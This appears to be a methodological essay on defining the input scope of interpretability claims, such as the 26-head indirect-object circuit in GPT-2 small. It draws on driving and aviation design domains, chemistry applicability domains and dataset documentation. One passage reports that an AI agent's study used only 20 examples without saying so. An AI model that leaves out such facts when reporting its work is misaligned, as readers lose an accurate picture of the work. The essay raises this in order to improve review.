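The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the terms differently. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the whole system has an operational domain, and each machine-learning component has its own ODD (EASA, 2024). EASA expects the component's ODD to be more detailed, with parameters such as the brightness or blur of a camera image. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's, or occasionally wider if that improves the model. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

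A circuit claim needs the same two levels of description. "Common English first names" is easy to understand, but the evidence for the 26-head circuit covers only single-token names. Someone with only that description can't tell whether "Siobhan" is in the domain without running the tokenizer.

### Attributes and ranges

Khastgir's list is a hierarchy with three top-level branches: scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Environmental conditions include weather, and weather includes rainfall, with suggested ranges from light rain (under 2.5 mm per hour) to a cloudburst (over 100 mm per hour).

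If an operational design domain (ODD) names an attribute without further detail, the system must handle every condition under that attribute. A manufacturer that writes "rainfall" has therefore included cloudbursts. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD must give that limit, according to a draft of ISO 34503 (ISO, 2022). By this rule, the claim that 26 attention heads "identify the indirect object" would include questions, pronouns and names of any length. Researchers making the claim would have to write "one-token names" or test longer ones.

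A range also needs a unit and a way of measuring it. The rainfall entry must state the time and area that the average covers, because a short burst can be much heavier than the average. For prompts, the meaning of "up to 25 tokens" depends on the tokenizer and on whether the count includes a start token. These details are easy to get wrong. One worked example in PAS 1883 allows curves with a radius below 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. It presumably means a curvature below 1/500 per metre, which is a radius above 500 m.

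Some limits depend on others. The same example allows motorways, but not in rain, and Khastgir points out that a yes/no checklist can't easily express this. A scope statement could similarly allow an extra sentence before the last clause, unless that sentence mentions the recipient. Wang and colleagues' results for the full model suggest this exception, but researchers would need to test the circuit before adding it to the statement.

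The table below applies the method to the prompts behind the 26-head claim. The "tested" column covers only the original faithfulness test.

| Attribute | Tested | Gaps | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Any other language | 2 |
| People named | Two | Three or more | 2 |
| Repeated names | All but the recipient's | The recipient's too; none, as in "he gave a drink to" | 3 |
| Clause and name order | Both names in one clause, recipient first; the same with the giver first | Names in separate clauses | 3 |
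| Length | Up to 25 tokens | 26–200 tokens; 201–1,024 tokens | 3 |

The last range stops at 1,024 because GPT-2 small can't process a longer input.

### What the definition doesn't mention

The worked example in PAS 1883 allows motorways and forbids minor roads, but doesn't mention slip roads, which a car needs to get onto a motorway. Whether the car may use them depends on how one treats road types that aren't mentioned. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes in ASAM's OpenODD format. Anything that the definition doesn't list is outside the domain in the restrictive mode and inside it in the permissive mode.

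A restrictive version of the 26-head claim would list the 15 templates and every word that can fill them. "John gave the keys to" would then be outside the domain, even if nobody had thought about keys. A permissive version might cover every English sentence that stops just before the recipient, except those that repeat both names. It would include sentences with keys, sentences with "alongside" and prompts of 800 tokens, without anyone having tested them. The reliability of a permissive claim therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for exceptions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the restrictive mode, so anyone writing a domain must specify each parameter explicitly.

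Felske and colleagues note that OpenODD also allows a separate mode for each attribute. The 26-head claim could be restrictive about sentence frames and permissive about places, if a test on new places showed that the choice of place hardly matters.

Two categories are enough for a vehicle, which either may drive somewhere or may not, but research needs a third for untested inputs. For example, the original 110-connection circuit is known to be unfaithful when the recipient's name appears twice, but perhaps nobody has tried it on an 800-token prompt. A restrictive definition puts both cases outside the domain without distinguishing them, so the statement should list known failures separately from untested inputs.

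### Counting combinations

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as a set of tuples, each with one value for every attribute. The number of possible tuples is the product of the numbers of values. For the table above, it is

2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108

The original test covers two of the combinations, one for each name order, or 1.9%. This percentage is the test coverage, which is a share of combinations, whereas a claim's coverage is a share of inputs.

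In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) counted the input combinations for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided its five variables into ranges, which gave about 55 million combinations. Treating two variables as fixed left 192,000 (100 ranges of relative altitude × 32 of vertical speed × 60 of time until the aircraft are closest).

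They then removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the system's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near collision means coming within 100 feet vertically. With t seconds left, the altitude difference therefore matters only up to

100 + 53t feet

Ten seconds before the closest point, this is about 630 feet, so the test can leave out aircraft that are 1,000 feet apart. The test also leaves out cases in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. That exclusion is harder to justify, because an aircraft that is moving away can turn back, perhaps on the system's own advice.

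After both steps, 76,416 combinations remained. The researchers' 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations weren't designed for coverage.

Few limits on prompts are as firm as a limit on climbing speed. GPT-2's maximum input length is one of them. Its developers also filtered most non-English text out of its training data, which is a fair reason to restrict the claim to English. That leaves 54 combinations, and the original test covers 3.7% of them. Rare or odd combinations are still possible sentences, so excluding them requires an argument that they don't matter for the claim.

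Testing all 54 combinations with 100 prompts each would take only 5,400 prompts, but 15 attributes with three values each would give more than 14 million combinations. Software testers often settle for pairwise testing, in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Nine well-chosen combinations of the 54 are enough for this. Changing one attribute at a time from a single starting prompt takes eight combinations and shows which change caused a failure. But it never tests two changes together, so it would miss a circuit's failure if it occurred only on long prompts with three people. Both methods can miss a failure that requires three particular values at once.

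A claim can fail on a combination that counts as covered. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once a single data point falls into it, whatever the system did there, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Nainani and colleagues' prompts with a repeated recipient would raise the test coverage of the 26-head claim to 7.4% if they included both name orders, even though the original circuit was unfaithful on them. Each cell of a coverage table should therefore give a score and the number of prompts instead of a tick.

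The choice of ranges also affects the result, since one prompt of 26 tokens would count as covering the whole range from 26 to 200. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower ranges where an attribute matters more for safety, though their own example uses equal ranges. They also acknowledge that giving every combination the same weight can direct effort towards unlikely conditions. Authors who know how often each combination occurs in real use can report those frequencies beside the score.

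### Noticing that an input is outside

The ISO draft requires a vehicle to compare current conditions with its ODD while driving. It also calls for enough warning before the vehicle reaches the boundary for it to stop safely, ask a person to take over or continue with reduced capability. ISO says the published standard does not cover detailed monitoring requirements. For aviation, EASA expects developers to specify how they will monitor a component's domain and detect inputs unlike its training data.

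If the 26-head claim is restricted to prompts built from the templates and word lists, a short program can check whether a prompt is covered. A wider domain, such as "sentences in which 'and' joins two names", requires software that recognizes names and grammar, and this software sometimes makes mistakes. The paper should then report how often the software is wrong, because its errors change which inputs the claim covers in practice.

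The check itself needs tests. ISO recommends scenarios inside, outside and at the boundary of the domain, partly to make sure that nobody can use the system outside that domain. For the circuit, a boundary test could replace "and" with "alongside" in an otherwise normal prompt and see whether the program rejects the prompt.

An operational design domain also needs a rule for handling inputs that fall outside it. Suppose a company uses a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the domain check shows that a prompt is longer than any in the probe's tests. The company could send the prompt to a person or to a second detector. If it let the prompt through, an attacker could avoid the probe by writing a longer prompt. But if most real prompts are outside the domain, it is impractical to have a person review them all, and the company needs a probe with a wider domain.

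### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have a closer parallel, because their domains belong to scientific predictions and not to machines. They use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. The third is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. (The fifth asks for a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.)

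One common way to compute the domain uses leverage, which measures how far a new case is from the data that the model learned from. With the training cases as rows of a matrix X and the new case as a vector x, both including a 1 for the intercept, the leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

A common warning limit is three times the average leverage of the training cases, or 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of training cases.

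With one descriptor, the formula becomes

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S

where x̄ is the descriptor's mean in the training data and S is the sum of squared distances from that mean. Take an invented model fitted to 20 chemicals, with a mean of 2 and S = 20. It has two coefficients, so the limit is 3 × 2 / 20 = 0.3. A chemical with a value of 3 has a leverage of 0.05 + 1/20 = 0.1 and is inside. One with a value of 5 has a leverage of 0.05 + 9/20 = 0.5 and is outside.

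The method applies most directly to probes, which are also fitted models. A probe on GPT-2 small's 768-number activations has 769 coefficients, including the intercept. With only 300 training prompts, XᵀX has no inverse, so researchers would first have to reduce each activation to fewer numbers. If they reduced it to ten, the leverage limit would be 3 × 11 / 300 = 0.11. For the 26-head claim, they could compute a new prompt's leverage from the activations at the final "to", using the tested prompts as X.

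A leverage score doesn't require anyone to list attributes in advance, and it may flag an unfamiliar sentence even if no one can describe what is unusual about it. But it can miss a difference in the numbers discarded during the reduction, and a claim can also fail on inputs close to the tested ones. The Mary-and-John circuit failed on sentences about necklaces that came from the same kind of templates as the sentences it succeeded on. A leverage score is therefore more useful for warning that an input is unfamiliar than for guaranteeing that a claim holds on a familiar one.

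### Limits of the analogy

Road engineers had good reason to list rain as a condition before testing any particular car, because they know how water affects cameras and tyres. Language has no agreed list of conditions. The five attributes in the table look sensible, but none would have led anyone to replace "and" with "alongside" or to group the prompts by object. Researchers could test all 54 combinations and report 100% test coverage while still using "and" in every prompt.

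Adding rows to the list helps, and the road standards allow new attributes. EASA wants subject experts to check whether a component's parameters and ranges are complete. For the 26-head claim, a reviewer who knew the later experiments would ask for rows on the conjunction and the object. But the test coverage figure always depends on the list, so a paper should print the two together.

The difference from engineering is partly one of degree. EASA notes that some parameters must be defined by meaning, especially in computer vision. Stefani and colleagues also warn that covering the input conditions doesn't guarantee even coverage of a model's internal representations, because similar inputs may have representations that are far apart. A learned driving system can therefore also depend on something that no standard lists.

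Another difference is that a vehicle's operator can keep it in the garage when it snows, but researchers who publish a claim like "GPT-2 identifies indirect objects this way" can't stop others from applying it to a different model or a long document. The people who rely on the claim can still enforce its domain. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a prediction can replace a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain. A company could adopt a similar rule for its monitors and disregard a probe's result on any input outside the stated domain.

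The most important difference is that engineers choose a design domain, while researchers have to discover where a mechanism operates. An engineer whose car fails in heavy rain can improve the car or exclude heavy rain, and either makes the car safer to use. Researchers can also narrow their claim, but that doesn't change what the model does with the excluded prompts. If they exclude prompts about necklaces, then rings, then keys, after each failure, the remaining claim may be true but explain very little. They should therefore report the failures that led to each revision.

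Engineers discover some limits too. Felske and colleagues describe a NATO model that uses simulations of terrain and weather to find where an off-road vehicle can travel and how likely it is to get through. This is closer to what circuit researchers do when they run a circuit on new templates. Explanations might help engineers find such limits, since EASA lists finding a model's boundaries as one reason to explain it to developers. An explanation tested on 15 templates could suggest where to look for a boundary, but the boundary itself would still need testing.

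## What dataset and model documentation offers

Much of a scope statement describes collections of text, and machine-learning researchers have had forms for describing datasets and models since about 2018. Some of the questions on these forms apply to a prompt set almost unchanged. Large studies of how people fill in the forms also give some idea of how they would fill in a scope statement.

### Questions that suit a prompt set

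*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. The questions are worded to discourage yes/no answers. The paper recommends that creators read all of them before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

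Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, also in 2018. A data statement records which variety of a language the texts are in and describes the people who wrote and labelled them. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model's version, intended use, performance and limitations. They should also give separate results for different groups. For a prompt set, the groups could be prompts that share a template or a name order.

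Datasheets and model cards are now old proposals. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers proposing them have over 2,000 citations each, but that the documents people produce are often inconsistent and incomplete.

The table lists some questions that matter for sentences built from templates, with possible answers for Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John prompts. It omits questions about consent or pay, which hardly matter for such sentences.

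| Topic | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why does the set exist? | To find the parts of GPT-2 small that choose the recipient's name |
| Composition | Do the items come from a larger set? | The paper names no larger set of templates |
| Collection | How did the sampling work, and with what probabilities? | Random words in 15 templates; proportions of the two name orders not given |
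| Filtering | What did the creators leave out? | Words longer than one token |
| Language variety | Which kind of which language? | English, with English first names |
| Recommended uses | What is the set good for? | Testing which of two names a model prefers |
| Discouraged uses | What should nobody use it for? | Conclusions about other wordings, or about sentences that repeat both names |

The datasheet questions that could most help interpretability researchers are what larger set a sample comes from, whether the sample represents that set, and how the dataset's creators checked. For the Mary-and-John prompts, the answer would be that the 15 templates aren't a random sample of any larger set.

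Another question about cleaning is whether the creators kept the raw data. Researchers who drop the prompts a model gets wrong could keep them in a separate file, so that others can test the circuit on the model's mistakes.

Nobody can list every bad use of a dataset. *Data Cards* (2022), a later template, therefore asks only for known suitable and unsuitable uses.

Gebru and colleagues also tested their questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had a section of their own, so the researchers moved them into the sections on each stage of the work. It might similarly help to put each exclusion in a scope statement beside the entry it limits. An entry on names could read "one token only, longer names not tested", with the exclusion stated there instead of in a limitations paragraph at the end.

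### Which sections people fill in

Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing models and datasets, suggests a standard structure for model cards and dataset cards. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed the 7,433 non-empty dataset cards on the site in March 2023. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards from October 2022.

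| Dataset card section | Filled in | Model card section | Filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional information (licence, citation) | 58% | Training | 74.3% |
| Description | 46% | Limitations | 17.4% |
| Structure | 34% | Evaluation | 15.4% |
| Creation | 15% | Citation | 14.4% |
| Limitations, biases and social impact | 8% | Environmental impact | 2.0% |

These are shares of existing cards, and most datasets and models had no card. About 2.5% of all datasets and 7% of all models had a section on limitations. Of the sections on uses in model cards, only 8.1% mentioned misuse or uses outside the model's scope.

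Popular models did better. Of the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. But 89.2% of those sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model isn't meant for production, which could appear on almost any card.

Both studies searched for keywords or standard headings, so they may have missed limitations listed under unusual headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found usage information under 97 different headings in 100 model cards. It also graded how thoroughly each card covered a topic. Roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope use, and many mentioned limitations, though rarely in depth. The 60% is a share of cards, so it can't be compared with the earlier 8.1%, which is a share of sections on uses.

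There is little sign of a large improvement since. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to convert the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable records. Of these records, 39.4% named a dataset and 16.7% listed technical limitations. The tool found no intended use for any model, probably because of a fault in the tool, so the other figures may also be too low. Popular models are again an exception. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 popular model cards explicitly covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

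One figure from this research was later repeated without its original scope. Yang and colleagues found that the section on limitations and biases made up 2.1% of the words in the 100 most popular dataset cards. In their discussion, they restate this as about 2% of cards having such a section. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, then cite the study for a completion rate below 2%, although its own table gives 8%.

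Arda and colleagues' main results are about papers that introduce datasets, not cards. They used a language model to extract 30 kinds of information from the papers, and people checked the results for 102 of them. Limitations appeared in 95% of those 102 papers and known biases in 74%, but only 26% gave the period in which the data was collected. These were mostly popular datasets, so this isn't a clean comparison with cards, but peer review probably explains part of the difference, since nobody reviews a card before it goes online.

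Interpretability researchers mostly make their claims in papers, where the main problem may be vague limitations sections rather than missing ones. Papers may also leave out dull facts, such as the number of reference sentences behind each average.

### What to automate

Software can fill in many of the routine details. Almost 85% of the environmental impact sections in Liang and colleagues' study seem to have come from tools that build a model and write part of its card. Similarly, the code that runs a circuit experiment could record the model, the seed, the range of prompt lengths and the number of prompts per template.

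A fixed template probably helps too. Yang and colleagues compared Hugging Face dataset cards with dataset pages on GitHub, which has no standard structure for them. On GitHub, 57% of headings were unique, compared with 3% on Hugging Face. Only 9% of GitHub pages described the dataset's structure, compared with 34% of Hugging Face cards. The two sites have different users, so the template may not account for the whole difference. Even with the template, only 8% of Hugging Face cards covered limitations, compared with 2% of GitHub pages.

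Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the questions to make people think. This is a good reason for authors to write the exclusions themselves, but details such as the random seed can be filled in automatically. Using a language model to write the exclusions is also risky. Arda and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to fill in fields even when a paper had no information on them, so a model writing a scope statement might list a test that nobody ran.

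Writing a model card by hand doesn't take long. For an experiment on whether cards increase downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, averaging 40 minutes and about 600 words each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch, but there was no clear effect in the other. Researchers should need less time to write a scope statement for one circuit they studied themselves.

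### Croissant and the NeurIPS requirement

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Croissant*, and Arda and colleagues report that over 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), a Croissant file has four parts: general facts such as the name and licence, a list of the data files, the structure of the records in them, and details for machine learning, such as which records are for training and which are for testing.

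For the Mary-and-John sentences, each record could contain the full prompt, the template number, the name order, both names, the place and the object. Anyone could then load the prompts and compute a separate score for each template without writing new code to read the files. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) presented in February, can also record where a dataset came from and how people processed it, so a researcher could link a filtered prompt set to the unfiltered one.

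Hosting sites generate much of the file automatically, but not the parts on limitations and use. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires authors to add these. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced the rule in May in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, leaving the fields out may be grounds for rejection.

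Two of the required fields come close to a scope statement. One is for limitations, including uses that the authors advise against. The other asks what the data measures, and for which uses the authors have and haven't established that it does so reliably. The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* wants specific answers. Its example is a medical imaging benchmark with only European data, whose authors should write that results don't generalize to other healthcare systems. For the Mary-and-John prompts, the two entries could read:

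```json
{
  "rai:dataLimitations": "15 English templates, all with 'and' between the names. One-token names only. Not recommended as evidence about indirect objects in general.",
  "rai:dataUseCases": "Validated for testing whether GPT-2 small ranks the recipient above the giver. Not validated for other models or languages."
}
```

The rule covers submissions in which a dataset is a key part of the contribution, so a circuit paper that uses a few home-made templates would normally not need such a file. The rule is also too new for anyone to have studied the answers. The conference's software can check that a file is valid and reasonably complete, but not whether it lists the exclusions that matter.

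### A configuration file for a sparse autoencoder

People who train sparse autoencoders already publish machine-readable records, often without having to write them by hand. The software library SAELens saves the settings of each training run in a file. The example below comes from *sae_lens_final*, a 2024 tutorial run by the Hugging Face user BayesianMonster. The release is minor, but its settings are easy to follow.

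| Setting | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `model_name` | gpt2-small | The model that produced the activations |
| `hook_name` | blocks.8.hook_resid_pre | The activations entering layer 8, counting from zero |
| `dataset_path` | NeelNanda/openwebtext-tokenized-9b | The training text, already split into tokens |
| `training_tokens` | 122880000 | The amount of text in the run |
| `context_size` | 1024 | The length of each stretch of text, in tokens |
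| `prepend_bos` | true | A start token goes before each stretch |

The autoencoder's settings file describes its inputs more exactly than many papers do. The settings imply 120,000 stretches of text, each as long as GPT-2 small can process. Software could read the file and warn a user who is about to run the autoencoder without a start token. For a chat model, the dataset line would also show whether the training text included conversations, which made a large difference to the refusal features Kissane and colleagues looked for.

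But the file gives only the dataset's address, not its revision, so the text at that address could change. It has no entry for the text's language or for any filtering, and readers have to know or look up that OpenWebText is a collection of web pages. If the "9b" in the name stands for nine billion tokens, the run used at most 1.4% of them, and the file doesn't identify which ones.

The model entry is also incomplete, because the file gives the version of SAELens but not of TransformerLens, which loaded GPT-2 small. The file lists no special loading options, so the defaults applied, but without the TransformerLens version readers may not know whether the weights were processed.

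For a claim about a single feature, the configuration file describes the training text but not the example text or the scoring text, because people usually write the labels after training ends. A paper therefore can't cite the file to show which inputs the claim "this feature responds to living rooms" covers.

### Data without a claim

None of these forms has a field for a reference distribution. Adding one to a datasheet wouldn't solve the problem, because the same sentences can have different roles in different experiments. A datasheet for Mary-and-John sentences would be the same whether they served as test prompts, as in Wang and colleagues' work, or also supplied the replacement values, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

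Existing forms can record part of the connection. Datasheets include a question about whether a dataset makes relationships between its items explicit, and a Croissant file could put each test prompt and its reference prompt in the same record. A reader would then know which prompts are paired, but not which activations the researchers replaced, at which tokens, or whether they averaged the activations first.

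The NeurIPS question about validated uses is the closest to a question about a claim, but it concerns what the data measures. Mary-and-John prompts about necklaces are a good test of which name GPT-2 small prefers, but the circuit can fail on them even when the model answers correctly. The claim about the circuit would then need correcting, even though the description of the dataset is still accurate.

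It therefore makes sense to keep the scope statement separate from the dataset records. The statement can link to one record for the test prompts and another for the reference inputs, and describe how the experiment used each. If the circuit is later found to fail on a new kind of prompt, the authors can narrow the claim without changing either record, and other papers that use the same prompts for a different claim can keep citing those records.

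## Writing a full statement and checking one

The original paper contains most of the facts needed for a scope statement about the 26-head circuit, but they are spread across the main text and thirteen appendices. The statement below uses only evidence from that paper, so Wang and colleagues could have written it in 2022. "Not given" marks information the paper doesn't provide.

### The statement for the 26-head circuit

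- **Claim:** In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads, each kept at one token position, reproduce most of the model's average preference for the recipient's name over the giver's. All MLPs stay on.
- **Model variant:** GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. *Not given:* the revision of the weights, the numerical precision, any processing of the weights, and whether prompts began with a special start token.
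- **Prompts and templates:** 15 English templates in two name orders, with random one-token names, places and objects. "And" joins the two names, the giver's name returns as the subject of the next clause, and the text stops just before the recipient. *Not given:* the word lists, the share of each name order, and the number of prompts behind the faithfulness score.
- **Length:** *Not given.* Counting the words in the templates gives about 14 to 20 tokens.
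- **Reference distribution:** sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. Each replacement is a head's average at one token position over sentences from one template. The averages keep the sentence frame and the fact that a name comes next, but not the repetition of a name. *Not given:* the number of sentences in each average.
- **Metric and result:** the logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the giver's, averaged over prompts. The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, or 87%. *Not given:* a margin of error, and separate scores for each template and name order.
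- **Tested and failed:** The circuit's score differed from the model's by up to 3.09 when the authors searched for the most damaging heads to knock out of both. The full model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts that repeat the recipient's name.
- **Not tested:** the circuit itself on prompts that repeat the recipient's name, other templates, longer names, long documents, other languages, and other models (apart from a brief look at GPT-2 medium).

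The length entry is an estimate, but another number in the paper supports it. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the average prompt must have about

26 / (144 × 0.011) = 16.4 tokens

The 15 templates, counted by hand, average about 16. Readers can do this check only because the authors happened to report the percentage.

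The start token is unclear for a different reason. One appendix mentions "the start token" in passing, a phrase that could mean a special marker or the first word of the prompt.

The experiment in Appendix A doesn't belong in the length entry, because it didn't test the whole circuit on longer prompts. The researchers took the outputs of the four heads that suppress "John" from sentences with longer openings, where the two "Johns" were still the same distance apart, and patched them into prompts of the usual length. The logit difference hardly moved, from 3.56 to 3.57, which suggests that these heads don't depend on how far into the text "John" appears.

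Wang and colleagues released their code, which should settle most of the open entries. Separate scores for each template would probably require a new run.

Later research would change the last two entries more than the first. Prompts that repeat the recipient's name would move from "not tested" to "tested and failed", because the original circuit is unfaithful on them. The statement would also need to include the finding that the circuit rarely reproduces the model's mistakes. The claim could stay as it is, since it concerns an average preference on a stated set of prompts. A claim without those limits, such as "A circuit of 26 heads identifies the indirect object", would need rewriting.

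### Two sentences for an abstract

Few abstracts have room for eight entries. A short version could read:

> We kept 26 attention heads and all the MLPs in GPT-2 small and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three different names. On prompts from 15 English templates, the model still showed 87% of its average preference for the recipient's name over the giver's. This circuit failed our strictest test of completeness, and we did not test it on other wordings or in other models.

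This takes 63 words. It leaves out the name orders, the word lists and the prompt length, which a reader can look up in the full statement. It keeps the facts most likely to prevent a mistake. Someone who reads only the abstract may well apply the result to another wording or a larger model, but not knowing the numerical precision is unlikely to lead them astray.

The published abstract includes the model's name, the number of heads and an acknowledgement of "remaining gaps in our understanding", but it leaves out the templates and the 87%.

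### Four checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can check a scope statement, or a paper that lacks one, in four steps:

1. Compare the nouns and verbs of the abstract with the tested inputs and the experiments.
2. Look for prompts that the authors dropped.
3. Put a test prompt next to its reference prompt and ask what stayed the same.
4. Run the circuit on one new template.

The paper is usually enough for the first and third steps. The second sometimes requires reading the code, and the fourth requires running it.

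The nouns in a claim identify the inputs it covers. In Wang and colleagues' abstract, the key phrase is "a natural language task called indirect object identification". According to the main text, sentences for this task begin with a dependent clause, such as "When Mary and John went to the store". But only five of the 15 templates begin this way. The other ten begin with a complete statement, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The mismatch does no harm here because the appendix prints every template. Without that list, a reviewer would have had to rely on a description that fits a third of the prompts.

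### What the verbs claim

Verbs show how strong a claim is. Joshi and colleagues sort claims and methods onto a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is for associations, such as a probe's accuracy. The middle rung is for the effects of interventions, such as ablation. The highest rung is for counterfactuals, or what would have happened on the same input under a different intervention. They also place claims about uniqueness or a complete mechanism there. The table gives some wordings from their codebook.

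| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| A probe, or a feature's activations | "predicts", "is decodable from" | "encodes", "represents" |
| Ablation or activation patching | "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" | "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

They applied this to 186 claims from 50 papers and could score all but one claim. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the scored claims, by one rung in 41.1% and by two in 12.4%. Tight word limits don't seem to be the reason, because the share was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%). Papers about circuits had the highest average share, at 64%.

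"About half" is a rough figure. Language models coded the claims, with some human oversight. When seven models coded the same claims independently, their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This was below the 0.6 target the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims coded as overly strong ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models. Claude Opus 4.5, which had produced the main result in an interactive session, coded only 41.9% as overly strong when it used the same fixed prompt as the others. Checking 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared.

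The share also depends on the coding rules. Joshi and colleagues treated "may encode" as equal to "encodes" because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader might conclude. They also counted "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, though authors often mean only the one they found. Recoding 12 claims whose coding depended only on such conventions lowered the share to 47%. They warn readers not to cite the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

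Even the list of verbs isn't settled. The codebook puts "encodes" on the highest rung, but the checklist at the end of the same paper uses "X encodes Y" as its example of an association. A reviewer who finds "encodes" in an abstract should therefore ask what it means there before objecting.

The score also ignores which inputs a claim covers, which is a more serious limitation for a scope statement. Suppose researchers ablate some heads on 15 templates and write, "In every English sentence, ablating these heads lowers the model's score." The claim would count as well worded because its verb fits the method. Joshi and colleagues mention generalizing from a single distribution as a common pattern but don't count it separately, so their study can't show how often abstracts make claims beyond the tested inputs.

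Their checklist includes the line "This applies to: (and not beyond)" for authors to complete. The example answer covers GPT-2 small and English subject–verb agreement, and excludes other languages, larger models and different tasks. This is a good start, but "English subject–verb agreement" is still too broad for many experiments. For example, the Pythia-1b circuit that Yao and colleagues tested lost about half of its effect when "often" came before the verb.

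### Missing prompts and unchanged words

A paper may drop prompts for good reasons, such as to study only the cases that a model gets right. A reader can start by searching for words like "correctly", "valid" and "subset" to find where this happened. The number of prompts generated should also match the number in the results, or the paper should explain the difference.

Sometimes only the code shows which inputs a study used. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by reading the report, running the code and filling in a checklist. One study it evaluated, also done by an AI agent, looked for the parts of a model that complete three-letter acronyms. The study reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. The original code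 had used only the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this, and the human reviewer didn't notice it.

The omission made the original result look slightly worse, so it probably wasn't meant to make the circuit look better. But the first 20 examples in a file are often a poor sample. If a program writes out all the prompts from one template before starting the next, the first 20 may all have the same wording.

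Wang and colleagues mention no filtering by the model's answers. They did exclude longer names, and they say so.

Comparing a test prompt with its reference prompt can reveal a gap that no number of prompts would fill. To find the heads in their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's activation with its activation from a paired sentence, in which they had changed only the names:

| Prompt | Text |
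|---|---|
| Test | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a necklace to |
| Reference | When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a necklace to |

A head that carried information only about the necklace would have the same activation in both runs. Replacing that activation would change nothing, so this search would miss the head however many pairs it used. Later studies found that the object does affect which name GPT-2 small chooses, and that the circuit does badly on some objects.

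The faithfulness test is different because it averages over sentences with different objects, which removes information about the necklace from the heads outside the circuit. A reviewer may therefore need to check what the reference inputs preserve in each experiment separately, even if the paper describes only one reference distribution.

### One new template

For the last check, the reviewer picks a sentence frame that the abstract's wording covers but the authors didn't use. For the 26-head claim, this could be "When Mary met John at the store, John gave a drink to". The reviewer runs the full model on it first to check that the model can do the task.

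Before testing the new template, the reviewer has to write reference sentences with three names for it, because Wang and colleagues computed their averages separately for each template. The reviewer also has to mark the tokens at which each group of heads stays on, such as the second "John" and the final "to". A hundred prompts in each name order should then be enough to detect a large failure. To judge a small drop, the reviewer needs to know how much the score varies among the original 15 templates, so it makes sense to ask the authors for a score for each template.

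A clear failure is enough to reject a claim about all sentences of this kind, but a success is only weak support for it. If we treat the new template as a random draw, one success shows with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of templates fail. The reviewer should therefore choose a template on which the explanation seems likely to fail, rather than a typical one.

Bai and colleagues automated a similar test with MechEvalAgent. It checked whether each finding held on a new model and on a new input, and whether any new method worked on a similar task. They used it to evaluate 30 research outputs: ten AI replications of published work, ten AI studies of open questions, and ten code repositories written by people.

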